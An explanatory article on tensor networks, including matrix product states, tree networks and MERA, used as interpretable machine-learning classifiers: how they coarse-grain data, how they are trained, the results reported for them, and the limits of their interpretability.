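# Tensor networks and MERA as machine-learning models that are interpretable by design

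## What is a tensor network, and how can it coarse-grain data?

A tensor network represents a very large array of numbers as many small arrays, with a rule for multiplying them back together. Physicists began developing the method in the early 1990s to simulate quantum systems of many particles, whose complete description grows exponentially with the number of particles. Numerical analysts later developed the simplest such network independently (Valverde, García Olaizola and colleagues, 2026, *Quantum-inspired tensor networks in machine learning models*). Since 2016, researchers have also fitted tensor networks to data, using them as classifiers, models of probability distributions and compressed replacements for layers of neural networks.

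Two properties of tensor networks attract people who want to understand what a trained model does. First, the tensors combine only through multiplication and addition, so researchers can compute some facts about a trained model exactly from its weights. Second, in networks of certain shapes, each layer replaces a detailed description of the input with a shorter one at a larger scale, so researchers can inspect the computation in stages. It is harder to tell whether either property lets a person understand what the model has learned.

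### Tensors, contraction and diagrams

In this field a tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices. A vector has one index, a matrix has two, and a colour photograph has three (row, column and colour channel). Tensors with many indices are hard to store, because a tensor with N indices, each taking d values, holds d^N numbers. Twenty indices of ten values each already mean 10^20 entries. People therefore usually keep such tensors in implicit form, as operations between smaller tensors (Taylor, 2024, *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability*).

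A tensor network joins small tensors by contraction, which means summing over an index that two tensors share. The dot product of two vectors, Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ, is the simplest case, and matrix multiplication is another. Contracting a three-index tensor with a vector removes one of the tensor's indices and leaves a matrix.

Formulas with many indices quickly become hard to read, so most of the literature uses a graphical notation that Roger Penrose introduced in 1971. Each tensor is drawn as a shape with one line, or leg, for every index. A line that joins two shapes stands for a contraction, and the free legs are the indices of the result. Taylor gives an example with ten tensors and thirteen summed indices. The drawing has no free legs, so the result must be a single number, which a reader of the formula could only find out by matching up letters. The contractions can be done in any order without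 changing the answer, but the order greatly affects the amount of computation. In Taylor's example, one order creates an intermediate tensor whose size grows exponentially with the length of the network, while another never produces an intermediate tensor with more than three legs.

The diagrams are exact instructions, but only for multilinear operations, which are linear in each input taken separately. Barbiero (2026), in *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures*, translates them one to one into PyTorch, the common programming library for neural networks. Ordinary neural networks also apply nonlinear functions between their layers. Taylor draws these functions as bubbles around part of the diagram, and everything inside a bubble has to be contracted before the function can act. The order of contraction is therefore no longer a free choice, and the weights of several layers can no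 longer be merged before any input arrives.

### A linear model in a very large space

A model built only from multiplication and addition sounds too weak to recognise a handwritten digit. The way round this is a feature map, a fixed function that turns each input value into a small vector before the network acts. Take the map that sends a pixel of brightness x to the vector (1, x). For three pixels, multiply the three vectors together in every combination, choosing one component from each. The result has eight entries: 1, x₁, x₂, x₃, x₁x₂, x₁x₃, x₂x₃ and x₁x₂x₃. This array of products is Φ(x), and the model gives each entry a weight and adds up:

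f(x) = W · Φ(x)

The function is linear in Φ(x) and in the weights W, yet it contains every possible interaction between the pixels. *Exponential Machines* (Novikov, Trofimov and Oseledets, 2016), which uses this map, gives a simple example of why interactions are useful. In a set of reviews that includes "I liked it" and "I did not like it", neither "like" nor "not" alone shows whether a review is negative, but the two together strongly suggest that it is. The paper's formula has one weight for each subset of the features. To sort inputs into several classes, the model uses a separate W for each class and picks the class with the largest output.

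Other feature maps work in the same way. *Supervised Learning With Quantum-Inspired Tensor Networks* (Stoudenmire and Schwab, 2016) maps each pixel x to (cos(πx/2), sin(πx/2)), a unit vector modelled on the quantum state of a two-level particle. A white pixel becomes (1, 0) and a black one (0, 1). For a picture in pure black and white, Φ(x) has a single nonzero entry, so f(x) equals a single entry of W. An unrestricted W would therefore be a lookup table with a separate entry for every such picture. It could fit any training set, but there would be no reason to expect sensible answers for pictures outside that set.

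It would also be impossible to store. MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has images of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so W has 2^784 entries, roughly 10^236. A tensor network replaces W with something far smaller, and the simplest choice is a chain, which physicists call a matrix product state (MPS) and mathematicians a tensor train. Each pixel gets its own three-index tensor. One index has two values and meets the pixel's feature vector; the other two connect to the neighbours on the left and right. The number of values that a connecting index can take is the bond dimension, m. With m = 20 every tensor holds 2 × 20 × 20 = 800 numbers, and the chain holds 784 × 800, or about 627,000. (The true figure is a little lower, because the two end tensors have only one neighbour.)

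The chain can be evaluated without computing W. Contracting a pixel's vector (1, x) with its tensor gives a 20 × 20 matrix, equal to one fixed matrix plus x times another. The output is the product of these matrices from left to right, with a row vector at the left end and a column vector at the right end to make the result a single number. Novikov and colleagues proved that the computation grows only in proportion to the number of inputs times the square of the bond dimension.

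With a bond dimension of m = 1, the matrices are single numbers and f(x) is a product of separate factors, one per pixel, so no pixel can change the form of another's contribution. With m = 2, pixel k can have the matrix with rows (1, wₖxₖ) and (0, 1). Multiplying two such matrices adds their upper-right corners, so the product along the whole chain has w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … in that corner. Because two dimensions are enough to carry this running total, any linear model, including logistic regression, is a chain with m = 2. Larger values of m let the left part of the picture affect the right part in more independent ways. A chain with a large enough bond dimension can represent any W, but for 784 pixels that can take a bond dimension of 2^392 in the middle, so the chain saves parameters only if the data allow a small m.

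### Chain, tree and MERA

A chain arranges the inputs in a line, which suits sentences better than images. Stoudenmire and Schwab had to read their images row by row, so vertically adjacent pixels were a full row apart in the chain.

A tree tensor network (TTN) has the inputs as its leaves. Each tensor in the first layer merges two or more neighbouring inputs into one index, the next layer merges those indices, and so on up to a single tensor at the top. With pairwise merging, eight inputs need three layers and a thousand need ten. Two adjacent inputs may sit in different branches and be combined only near the top. The multiscale entanglement renormalization ansatz (MERA) is a tree with extra tensors, called disentanglers, that link neighbouring branches at every layer. These links create many closed loops in the network diagram, which a tree doesn't have. In physics, an ansatz is an assumed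 form whose details remain to be fitted.

### Coarse-graining and renormalization

Coarse-graining means replacing a detailed description with one that has fewer variables but keeps what matters at a larger scale. To save time, Stoudenmire and Schwab coarse-grained their images before training. They divided each 28 × 28 image into blocks of 2 × 2 pixels and replaced each block with its average, which left 14 × 14 = 196 numbers; a second round would leave 49.

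Averaging keeps the overall brightness of a region but discards the arrangement inside it. A block of four pixels averages to 0.5 whether it has white above black, white to the left of black, or uniform grey, so averaging is the wrong summary for a task that depends on the direction of edges. Each layer of a tree or of MERA also coarse-grains the data, but training can determine what the layer keeps.

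Renormalization is repeated coarse-graining with a record of how the description changes from scale to scale. Bény (2013), in *Deep learning and the renormalization group*, explains it for a grid of random variables, which could be atoms in a crystal or pixels in an image. Physicists often describe such a grid by an energy function, a sum of terms that each involve only a few neighbouring sites, which determines the probability of every configuration. Predicting how close neighbours behave together is fairly easy, but the computation needed to do this for distant sites by direct simulation grows exponentially with the distance. Renormalization addresses this by defining new variables, such as block averages, and looking for a new energy function, again with only local terms, that governs them. Repeating the step gives a series of energy functions, each of which can be used to predict behaviour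 at its own scale easily. Simply shrinking an image does not provide such rules for how the new pixels behave.

The method works only with well-chosen variables. Bény likened good ones to higher-order concepts. For images, he suggested, they might represent edge orientations at one level, then arrangements of edges, and at the top what the whole picture shows. He also said the comparison with physics is limited because many physical systems obey local rules, whereas the probability distribution of natural images probably does not follow from rules about neighbouring pixels.

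### From physics to trainable models

The same paper is an early attempt to turn MERA into a learning method, though Bény ran no experiments. MERA coarse-grains when read from bottom to top. Bény read it from top to bottom, so that each layer adds sites and turns a crude configuration into a more detailed one. He also replaced the quantum operations with ordinary random ones. Each layer can then add correlations only at its own scale, and the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the number of sites. He proposed training the layers in order, starting with the finest. After training the first layer, one has to coarse-grain the training data by running that layer backwards. Bény identified this as the difficult step and said it might require sampling.

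Working models appeared in 2016 and were chains of tensors. Stoudenmire and Schwab trained theirs by adapting a standard algorithm from quantum physics. The algorithm merges two neighbouring tensors, adjusts the result to reduce the error on the training images, and splits it again with a singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a weighted sum of simple terms. It keeps only the m terms with the largest weights, then moves one step along the chain. Because the number of terms with large weights varies along the chain, each bond can settle at its own size during training.

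Two or three passes along the chain were enough. On the shrunken MNIST images, a maximum bond dimension of 10 gave about 5 per cent test error, 20 gave 2 per cent, and 120 gave 0.97 per cent, or 97 mistakes in 10,000 images. By the counting rule above, the largest of these chains had up to 5.6 million parameters, instead of the 2^196 entries of the full W. A small fact about the data could also be read directly from the trained weights. In *Supervised Learning with Tensor Networks*, the conference version of the paper, Stoudenmire and Schwab reported that the first and last tensors had separated completely from the rest of the chain. These tensors belonged to corner pixels, which are white in every image and so carry no information about the digit.

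Novikov and colleagues published their chain in the same month and designed it for tables of features. Their largest weight tensor, for an HIV dataset with 160 features, had 2^160 entries. They used a bond dimension of 4, at which the chain holds only about 5,000 numbers, but the model still overfitted its 1,300 training examples. Training also stalled from random starting values and made progress only when they started from an ordinary linear model written as a chain. Compressing the weights made the model small enough to store and run, but didn't make it easy to train or guarantee that it would generalise.

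### Built-in and after-the-fact interpretability

To understand why a model gives the answers it does, researchers can either train whatever performs best and analyse it afterwards, or restrict the model beforehand so that its own computation serves as the explanation. Rudin (2018) made the best-known case for restriction in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, arguing that explanations added to opaque models in medicine or criminal justice tend to perpetuate bad practice. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) criticise the tools now used on language models on similar grounds. For instance, a probe, which is a small classifier trained on a network's internal activity, can show that some piece of information is present there but not whether the network uses it.

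In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) count a model as interpretable by design only if its interpretable components lie on the path of the computation, so that changing them changes the output. Every tensor in a chain or a tree lies on that path, but so does every weight in an ordinary neural network. The test therefore depends on what counts as "interpretable", and designers mean different things by the word. Steerling-8B, the language model that Madsen and colleagues built, routes its predictions through a module that uses a library of more than 33,000 human-readable concepts. The module makes up 4 per cent of the parameters and sits on top of a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. A tensor network has no named concepts, but its computation is simple enough to analyse exactly at every point. Gao and colleagues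 would class this closer to "functional transparency" than to "concept alignment". Valverde and colleagues, reviewing the field in 2026, found no standard way of measuring how interpretable such models are.

A person may be able to inspect every small part of a system and still not understand the whole. Physicists can write the complete local rules of a material as an energy function in a line or two, but its large-scale behaviour is so hard to derive from those rules that, as Bény remarks, most work in theoretical physics consists of extracting their consequences. Gao and colleagues describe the same problem in neural networks, where experiments that alter one internal component at a time give trustworthy local results that are difficult to assemble into an account of what the model does overall. In the chain for 784 pixels, a person can inspect all 627,000 numbers, but the output is a product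 of 784 matrices, and the effect of any one matrix can depend on all the others. Coarse-graining is one possible answer, since it would give a person a few variables to follow at each scale, provided that those variables mean something.

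## How does a tree tensor network learn its coarse-graining steps?

A tree tensor network needs a rule for what to keep at each merge. One simple rule, which needs no labels, is to find which combinations of values occur in the data and drop the directions that rarely occur. Stoudenmire (2018) built trees this way in *Learning Relevant Features of Data with Multi-scale Tensor Networks*, working one layer at a time from the pixels upwards and using labels only for the single tensor at the top.

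### Which directions the data use

The model is again f(x) = W · Φ(x), where W has one entry for each of the 2^N products of pixel features. By the representer theorem, the best W for a broad class of learning tasks is a weighted sum of the feature vectors of the training examples. With 60,000 training images, W therefore lies in a space of at most 60,000 dimensions, however large the full feature space is. Many of those dimensions matter little because the training vectors have only small components along them.

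The covariance matrix of the feature vectors measures how far they extend in each direction:

ρ = (1/n) Σⱼ Φ(xⱼ) Φ(xⱼ)ᵀ

Here n is the number of training examples, and ρ is a covariance matrix without the mean subtracted. Each eigenvector of ρ is a direction in feature space, and its eigenvalue is the average squared length of the training vectors along that direction. If the eigenvalue is zero, no training image has any component in that direction. If training includes a penalty λ on the size of the weights, directions with eigenvalues far below λ contribute almost nothing to W, so one can drop them before training.

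For MNIST, ρ has 2^784 rows, and nobody can diagonalise it directly. The tree gets round this by treating two indices at a time.

### One layer, step by step

1. Take the first two pixels and compute their reduced covariance matrix, ρ₁₂. It comes from ρ by tracing out every other pixel, which means setting that pixel's row index equal to its column index and summing. With two components per pixel, ρ₁₂ is a 4 × 4 matrix.
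2. Diagonalise ρ₁₂ to find its four eigenvectors and their eigenvalues.
3. Keep the D eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Side by side, they form a tensor U with two incoming indices, s₁ and s₂, and one outgoing index, t, which has D values.
4. Do the same for pixels 3 and 4, pixels 5 and 6, and so on. These tensors make up the first layer.
5. Apply the layer to the feature vector of every training image, which halves the number of indices.
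6. Treat the coarse-grained images as new data and return to step 1. If N is a power of two, log₂(N) rounds reach the top.

Because the eigenvectors have unit length and are at right angles to each other, U satisfies

Σ U(s₁,s₂; t) U(s₁,s₂; t′) = 1 if t = t′, and 0 otherwise,

where the sum runs over s₁ and s₂. A tensor with this property is an isometry. It rotates the space of the pixel pair until the chosen directions line up with the axes, and then discards the other axes. Stoudenmire suggested that this simple geometric reading could help people analyse a trained model.

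The number D follows from a cutoff ε that the user sets. The algorithm keeps just enough eigenvectors for the truncation error to stay below the cutoff:

E = (sum of the discarded eigenvalues) / (sum of all eigenvalues) < ε

Different tensors can therefore end up with different values of D. Steven White introduced the same rule for quantum systems in 1992. For a given D, the isometry made from the leading eigenvectors preserves as much of the training vectors' average squared length as possible.

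The procedure takes little compute because each image's feature vector is a product of small vectors, one per pixel. Tracing out a pixel only multiplies the image's contribution to ρ₁₂ by the squared length of that pixel's vector, so there is no need to construct the full ρ. After a layer of isometries, each image's feature vector is still a product, but of fewer vectors with more components each, so the same shortcut applies. For a fixed number of parameters, the compute needed grows in proportion to the number of images and the number of pixels.

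The shortcut also shows that the feature map Stoudenmire used, (1, x), gives darker images more weight. The squared length of this vector is 1 + x², so each fully black pixel doubles the weight of its image. In the algorithm as written, an image with ten extra black pixels counts 2^10 = 1,024 times as much in the choice of directions for the rest of the picture. Wall and D'Aguanno (2021), in *Tree tensor network classifiers for machine learning*, rebuilt the method with the map (cos ax, sin ax) and a = 0.1. They wanted vectors of length one, which a quantum computer can hold, but the change also gives every image equal weight.

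### Two pixels that always agree

Suppose that two pixels are both white in half of the images and both black in the other half, and that one-hot encoding represents white as (1, 0) and black as (0, 1). The pair's vector then has four entries, for white-white, white-black, black-white and black-black, and exactly one of them is 1. Averaging the outer product of this vector with itself over the images gives a matrix with ½, 0, 0, ½ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are ½, ½, 0 and 0, so keeping two of the four directions gives zero truncation error. One value of the merged index can stand for "both white" and the other for "both black". But because the two nonzero eigenvalues are equal, any rotated pair of axes in the same plane would work just as well, and each would mix the two patterns.

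The directions also depend on the feature map. With (1, x), the two patterns become (1, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1), which are not at right angles. If we ignore the weights from other pixels, two eigenvalues are again nonzero, about 2.15 and 0.35, but each eigenvector is now a mixture of the two patterns.

If the pixels are again one-hot encoded but disagree in one image out of 10,000, with both kinds of disagreement equally common, the last two eigenvalues rise to 0.00005. A cutoff of 10⁻³ still removes both directions, so when the pixels disagree, their merged vector is (0, 0). Since the image's feature vector is a product, the whole vector becomes zero, and so does the model's output for every class. This has little effect on average, but it would be a bad mistake if the disagreement marked a defect that the classifier was supposed to find.

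### Training the top

Together, the layers approximately diagonalise the full ρ. Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces data by their coordinates along the leading eigenvectors of a covariance matrix, and kernel PCA does the same after a feature map. People usually run kernel PCA on a table of inner products between all pairs of training examples, which for 60,000 images has 3.6 billion entries. Stoudenmire's algorithm instead works from ρ, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the table up to a constant factor. Without truncation the tree would reproduce kernel PCA exactly, but truncation makes the result an approximation whose accuracy depends on the data.

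None of these steps uses labels. In Stoudenmire's classifier, the merging stops when two indices are left, and a top tensor w assigns a weight to each combination of their values. All ten digits share one tree, but each has its own top tensor. The output is linear in w, so fitting w to the labels with a squared-error cost is ordinary linear regression on the coarse-grained features. The cost has no suboptimal local minima, and a few hundred steps of a standard solver were typically enough.

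| Data and method | Cutoff ε | Indices below the top | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, tree built from images alone | 10⁻³ | 107 and 151 values | 98.75% | 97.44% |
| MNIST, tree built from images alone | 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 328 and 444 values | 99.68% | 98.08% |
| MNIST, images mixed with a linear classifier | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 279 and 393 values | 99.80% | 98.11% |
| Fashion-MNIST, four tree layers under a chain | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 49 indices, up to about 30 values each | 95.38% | 88.97% |

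With the cutoff at 10⁻³, the indices had about 3 values above the first layer, at most 15 between the sixth and seventh layers, and 107 and 151 at the top. The top tensor therefore had 107 × 151 = 16,157 weights for each digit. Lowering the cutoff to 6 × 10⁻⁴ gave it nine times as many weights and reduced the test errors from 256 to 192 in 10,000. Stoudenmire used no weight penalty. He thought that building the lower layers without labels might itself help the model generalise, but wanted tests on harder data before relying on this.

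Mixing in a linear classifier lowers the risk that truncation removes something rare but important. One first trains a cheap linear classifier on the labels and writes its weights W as a chain. The weights define a second matrix, ρ_W, the sum of W Wᵀ over the classes. After rescaling both matrices so that their eigenvalues add up to one, the algorithm runs on the mixture

ρ_μ = μ ρ_W + (1 − μ) ρ

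and coarse-grains the classifier's weights along with the images at every layer. For the two pixels that rarely disagree, take the linear classifier x₁ − x₂, which is nonzero only when they do. With μ = 0.5 the eigenvalues become roughly 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.000025. The largest now belongs to the direction that distinguishes black-white from white-black, so the isometry keeps three directions and the classifier still works. On MNIST, the same value of μ improved accuracy by only 3 images in 10,000, which is too little to mean anything, but the top tensor needed a quarter fewer weights than in the best run on images alone.

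The merging can also stop early, so that fewer truncations accumulate. For Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing photographs in the same format as MNIST, Stoudenmire started from a linear classifier with 83 per cent test accuracy and computed only four layers, with μ = 0.9. Four layers leave 784 / 16 = 49 indices, which is too many for a single top tensor, so the model uses a matrix product state with bond dimension 300 instead. Each of the 49 tensors in this chain can have 30 × 300 × 300 entries, which makes about 130 million in all. The chain therefore contains nearly all of the model's parameters.

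For MNIST, Stoudenmire read the pixels row by row, as in the earlier chain, so no tensor below the fifth layer can combine vertical neighbours. After four layers each branch covers a strip of 16 pixels, and 21 of the 49 strips join the end of one row to the beginning of the next. A person would have little reason to look for parts of a digit in such strips. Stoudenmire proposed grouping the pixels in two dimensions instead. Wall and D'Aguanno shrank the images to 16 × 16 and merged the pixels within each row before merging the rows. After four layers each branch covers exactly one row, but vertical neighbours still meet only in the fifth layer or above.

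### Frequency and relevance

A direction can be common in the data and still be useless for predicting anything else. Bradley, Stoudenmire and Terilla (2019), in *Modeling Sequences with Quantum States*, used a different matrix that takes account of the rest of the data. They worked with chains and sequences, but their construction applies to any division of the data into two parts, such as the beginning and the end of a string. They first add up the one-hot vectors of all strings, each multiplied by the square root of its probability, and only then multiply the sum by its own transpose. Tracing out the end of the string gives a matrix whose entry for two beginnings a and a′ is

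Σ_b √(π(a,b) π(a′,b)),

where π(a,b) is the probability that the string begins with a and ends with b. The entry is large when the two beginnings are common and have the same continuations. If one instead averages the separate matrices of the strings, as in Stoudenmire's algorithm, one-hot data give zeros everywhere off the diagonal. The eigenvectors are then just the raw patterns and, as Bradley and colleagues point out, carry no further information.

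The difference is large on their test data, bit strings with an even number of ones. The first two bits are 00, 01, 10 and 11 equally often, so Stoudenmire's matrix has four eigenvalues of ¼, which gives no reason to drop any of them. But 00 and 11 have the same continuations, and so do 01 and 10. The matrix of Bradley and colleagues therefore has only two nonzero eigenvalues, both ½. One can choose the eigenvectors to represent an even and an odd number of ones so far, so the coarse-grained variable here has a meaning that a person can name.

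Labels can also guide the coarse-graining. In *Machine Learning by Unitary Tensor Network of Hierarchical Tree Structure*, Liu, Ran and colleagues (2017) trained every tensor in the tree on labelled images, merging four neighbouring patches at a time. These tensors are isometries too, but the images and labels together determine which directions the tensors keep. To update one tensor, they contract everything else in the network, including the training images and their labels, into a single "environment" tensor. The singular value decomposition of the environment then gives the isometry that best fits the labels while all other tensors stay fixed. They repeat this for each tensor in turn. Ten trees, each trained to distinguish one digit from all the others, classified MNIST images shrunk to 16 × 16. With bond dimensions between 8 and 10, they reached 98 per cent accuracy in training and 95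 per cent in testing. With only 1,000 training images per class, bond dimensions above 4 made the trees overfit and lowered the test accuracy.

Training all the tensors together is harder than fitting the top alone. In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) proved that for every function a given tree can represent, each local minimum with minimum-norm weights is also a global one. Gradient descent, the usual training method for neural networks, can still stall at saddle points, where the error is almost flat although lower values exist nearby. Their example is parity, whether the number of ones in a string is odd. A tree with bond dimension 2 can compute parity exactly, but gradient descent cannot learn parities of unknown sets of bits in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the length of the string.

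Building the tree without labels doesn't solve this problem. If the inputs are random bits and the label is their parity, every eigenvalue of ρ₁₂ is ¼, so the algorithm keeps all directions. The layers are easy to compute, but they don't compress the data, and the index grows from 2 values to 4, then 16, then 256.

The isometry condition alone is not enough to tell which standard of relevance shaped a tree, because a tree trained by any method can be converted to satisfy it. *Trainable Quantum Neural Network for Multiclass Image Classification* (Murota and Kobori, 2025) describes the conversion. Starting from the bottom, it splits each tensor by singular value decomposition into an isometry and a remainder, and multiplies the remainder into the tensor above. Every tensor below the top is then an isometry, and the tree's output is unchanged.

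### What the layers represent

Stoudenmire left open whether the layers learn a hierarchy of features like those researchers have observed in deep neural networks. Liu and colleagues had already examined their own label-trained trees layer by layer on CIFAR-10 photographs, using t-SNE, a method that plots high-dimensional points on a plane and tries to keep near neighbours together. The classes overlapped in the lower layers, gathered in different regions further up and formed two separate curves after the top layer, as one would expect from training on labels. The plots show at which layer the classes become easy to tell apart, but not which shapes or textures the tensors detect.

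Wall and D'Aguanno tried to see the features. An isometry also works in reverse, so they sent a vector from the top of the tree down through the layers to the pixels. The result has 2^256 entries, far too many to inspect, so they traced out all pixels but one, converted what remained into an average brightness, and repeated this for every pixel to obtain a picture.

They did this for a tree that separates zeros from ones almost perfectly. Its F₁ score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 0.9985 on the test images. The top index had 81 values, and the 81 pictures looked like blends of the two digits, some closer to a zero and others to a one. This is unsurprising, since nothing in the tree's construction separates the digits. The pictures of the trained weights for "zero" and "one" were also nearly identical. Only their difference showed a pattern, with higher weights for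 "one" at the centre and slightly higher weights for "zero" in a ring around it.

The pictures became much easier to tell apart when Wall and D'Aguanno forced the weight vectors of the two classes to have unit length and be at right angles to each other, but the test score fell to 0.979. The constraint can also add features that are not in the data, so a readable picture does not necessarily show a typical example. In a second experiment, which used phone sensors to detect whether a person was walking, the average signal for "not walking" was negative, although the inputs were magnitudes and could not be below zero. Wall and D'Aguanno suggested that the negative values might help keep the class vectors at right angles.

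Valverde and colleagues cite Stoudenmire's paper for their claim that trees and MERA extract features in a "structured and traceable manner". The networks are certainly structured, but Stoudenmire did not trace any feature through the layers, and Wall and D'Aguanno's pictures show only what reaches the top of the network.

In *A Multi-Scale Tensor Network Architecture for Classification and Regression*, Reyes and Stoudenmire (2020) fixed the coarse-graining layers in advance for audio recordings and temperature series, and trained only a chain on top. They set the layers to approximate a wavelet transform, which replaces each group of four neighbouring values with a fixed weighted sum. Because the layers were chosen rather than learned, we know what they compute for terms that involve a single input value. Where the model multiplies values that are close together, the layers deviate from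 the wavelet formula. Reyes and Stoudenmire accepted these deviations as part of the coarse-graining.

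## What does MERA add to a tree, and what does it cost?

A tree can relate two inputs only where their branches join, which for some neighbours is at the very top. With 1,024 inputs merged in pairs, inputs 1 and 2 meet in the first layer, but inputs 512 and 513 meet only in the tenth. If those two values depend on each other, nine layers have to carry details of both up to the top tensor. The details take up room in the internal indices, so the tree needs larger indices or has to drop something else. MERA adds tensors that connect inputs across branches, so it can handle such pairs in early layers. In physics these tensors greatly reduce computation, but they make a classifier much harder to evaluate.

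### Disentanglers

Guifré Vidal introduced the extra tensors, called disentanglers, for chains of quantum particles in *Entanglement renormalization* (2007). He considered a block of two sites, s₁ and s₂, with neighbours r₁ on the left and r₂ on the right. Before the block is merged, one disentangler acts on r₁ and s₁ and another on s₂ and r₂. Each has two incoming and two outgoing indices of the same size. It rotates the joint space of its two sites and discards nothing. An isometry then merges s₁ and s₂ and truncates the result, as in a tree.

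A small example shows why the rotation helps. Two neighbouring pixels sit on opposite sides of a block border, and both are white in half of the images and black in the other half. In the matrix that Bradley and colleagues used, each pixel has two eigenvalues of ½, so both blocks must keep two directions. A disentangler can leave the left pixel alone and replace the right one with 0 if the two agree and 1 if they differ. The right pixel then becomes 0 in every image. The left pixel still varies, but nothing across the border depends on it any more, and its matrix has a single nonzero eigenvalue. Each block can keep one direction instead of two, and inverting the disentangler recovers the original pixels.

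Vidal tested the method on a chain of quantum spins at a critical point, where correlations extend over all distances. With disentanglers, an index of 8 values at every layer kept the truncation error below 5 × 10⁻⁷ per step for blocks of up to 16,384 spins. He estimated that without disentanglers, the largest blocks would need 500 to 1,000 values.

### Why local quantities are cheap

Vidal (2008), in *A class of quantum many-body states that can be efficiently simulated*, defined the full network: alternating layers of disentanglers u and isometries w, with one tensor at the top. With bond dimension m, one can write u as a square matrix with m² rows and w as a matrix with m² rows and m columns. The conditions are

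uᵀu = uuᵀ = I, and wᵀw = I but wwᵀ ≠ I.

(Quantum tensors can contain complex numbers, which the transpose also conjugates.) The last inequality holds because nothing can restore the directions that w drops in the truncation.

These conditions matter when a calculation contains two copies of the network. For example, the squared length of the big tensor W is W contracted with itself at every site. Each disentangler u in the bottom layer is then contracted with its own transpose, and since uᵀu = I, the pair reduces to the identity. This leaves the isometries above contracted with their own transposes, so they cancel too, and so on up to the top.

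In quantum physics, a local quantity such as the average energy of two neighbouring particles has the same form, except that a small matrix sits between the two copies at those sites. This matrix separates the tensors directly above it from their mirror images, so they no longer cancel. Tensors that the matrix cannot affect still cancel, and those that remain form the causal cone of the chosen sites.

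The cone stays narrow at every height. Evenbly and Vidal (2013) explain in *Scaling of entanglement entropy in the (branching) multi-scale entanglement renormalization ansatz* that a layer of disentanglers widens it by at most one site at each end, while a layer of isometries roughly halves it. A block of 100 sites shrinks to about 51, then about 27, and eventually to around three, where the widening and the halving balance. Vidal found that the cone of a single site in a one-dimensional MERA never contains more than four lines at once. A network with 1,024 sites has 2,047 tensors, but only a few dozen lie in that cone.

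The computation needed for a local quantity therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of sites, N, but steeply with the bond dimension, m. Ferris and Vidal (2012), in *Variational Monte Carlo with the Multi-Scale Entanglement Renormalization Ansatz*, give a scaling of m⁹ log N for a one-dimensional MERA that merges sites in pairs and uses the same tensors throughout each layer, so doubling m multiplies the computation by 512. For a two-dimensional version, the scaling is m¹⁶ log N, and doubling m multiplies the computation by 65,536. This kept m below 8 on the computers of the time.

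### Why a data vector breaks the cancellation

A classifier computes W · Φ(x), which contains only one copy of W. The bottom disentanglers multiply the pixels' feature vectors instead of their own conjugate transposes, so nothing cancels.

A tree has no cancellation here either, but it doesn't need any, because each isometry turns a product of small vectors into a shorter product. A disentangler has two outgoing indices, and its output is usually not a product. Suppose two pixels both have the feature vector (1, 1), so their joint vector is (1, 1, 1, 1). A disentangler that rotates the middle two entries by 45° turns it into (1, √2, 0, 1). In any product of two 2-component vectors, the first entry times the last equals the second times the third. Here these are 1 and 0, so a computer has to store the two outgoing indices together. The next layer then joins them with more neighbours.

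The difficulty of contracting a MERA exactly depends on the size of the problem. *Practical learning method for multi-scale entangled states* (Landon-Cardinal and Poulin, 2012) describes an exact contraction that moves through the network from left to right. A vertical cut opens two bonds in each layer, or about 2 log₂ N in total. If each bond index can take m values, the intermediate tensor can have m^(2 log₂ N) entries. For 1,024 inputs, that is about a million when m = 2 but about 10¹⁸ when m = 8. Exact contraction is therefore feasible for a one-dimensional MERA with very small indices, and the paper proves that contracting two MERAs with m = 2 takes at most on the order of N⁵ steps. In two dimensions, a cut through the finest layer alone crosses bonds along a whole edge of the image, and the computation this method needs grows exponentially with the length of that edge.

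The same limit applies when a MERA represents a probability distribution over images. We can efficiently compute the joint distribution of a few neighbouring pixels, but not the probability of a complete image. Valverde and colleagues credit MERA with "efficient contraction", which is correct for local quantities but wrong for the output of a general MERA classifier.

### Evenbly's lookup tables

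*Number-state preserving tensor networks as classifiers for supervised learning* (Evenbly, 2022) avoids the problem by restricting the tensors. Each input is a whole number with a one-hot encoding, which physicists call a number state. Each tensor must map any definite combination of input values to a definite combination of output values. In the version Evenbly tested, each tensor's matrix has exactly one 1 in every row and zeros elsewhere, so a disentangler is a lookup table from two integers to two integers. The output is always a product again, and evaluating the network takes one lookup per tensor.

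The restriction also makes individual predictions easy to trace. For each input, every bond in Evenbly's networks has a single integer, whereas a bond inside a general tensor network carries a mixture of values that may have no separate meaning. A person can follow the integers from layer to layer, but they are arbitrary labels, and someone still has to work out what they stand for.

Training changes one table at a time. For each possible input and output of the table, the algorithm counts how many training examples would arrive with that input and be classified correctly if the table returned that output. It then picks the output with the highest count for each input, which is exactly optimal while the other tables stay fixed. To escape poor solutions, it sometimes picks a worse output, with a probability that falls exponentially with the number of correct classifications lost.

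These counts would take a lot of computation without a causal cone. Here the cone arises because the integers outside it are known for each example and can be passed upwards. It has the same shape as in Vidal's MERA, but the calculation needs one copy of the network instead of two, which halves the exponent. Evenbly estimates that the computation in two dimensions scales as about m⁸ instead of m¹⁶, multiplied by the number of training examples.

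He first tried chains on two arithmetic tasks with strings of 20 bits. For parity, he trained on 20,000 strings, about 2 per cent of the total. Every run either ended near chance or classified all 2²⁰ strings correctly. A bond dimension of 2 is enough to represent parity, but larger bond dimensions made training much more reliable. With a bond dimension of 4, 34 of 100 runs succeeded, and with 10, 96 did. For the remainder after division by 7, he trained on 30,000 strings, and the success rate rose from 75 to 96 per cent as the bond dimension increased from 9 to 16.

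He compared a tree with MERA on classifying strings of 24 numbers, each −1, 0 or 1, by whether their sum is positive, zero or negative. The training set contained 12,000 of the 3²⁴ possible strings. Each run began with 20 training sweeps in which the disentanglers did nothing, so the network was a tree. He then switched them on for another 40 sweeps. Over the best 90 of 100 runs, the tree's average test error was 14.91 per cent and MERA's was 1.86 per cent, with training errors of 14.15 and 1.13 per cent.

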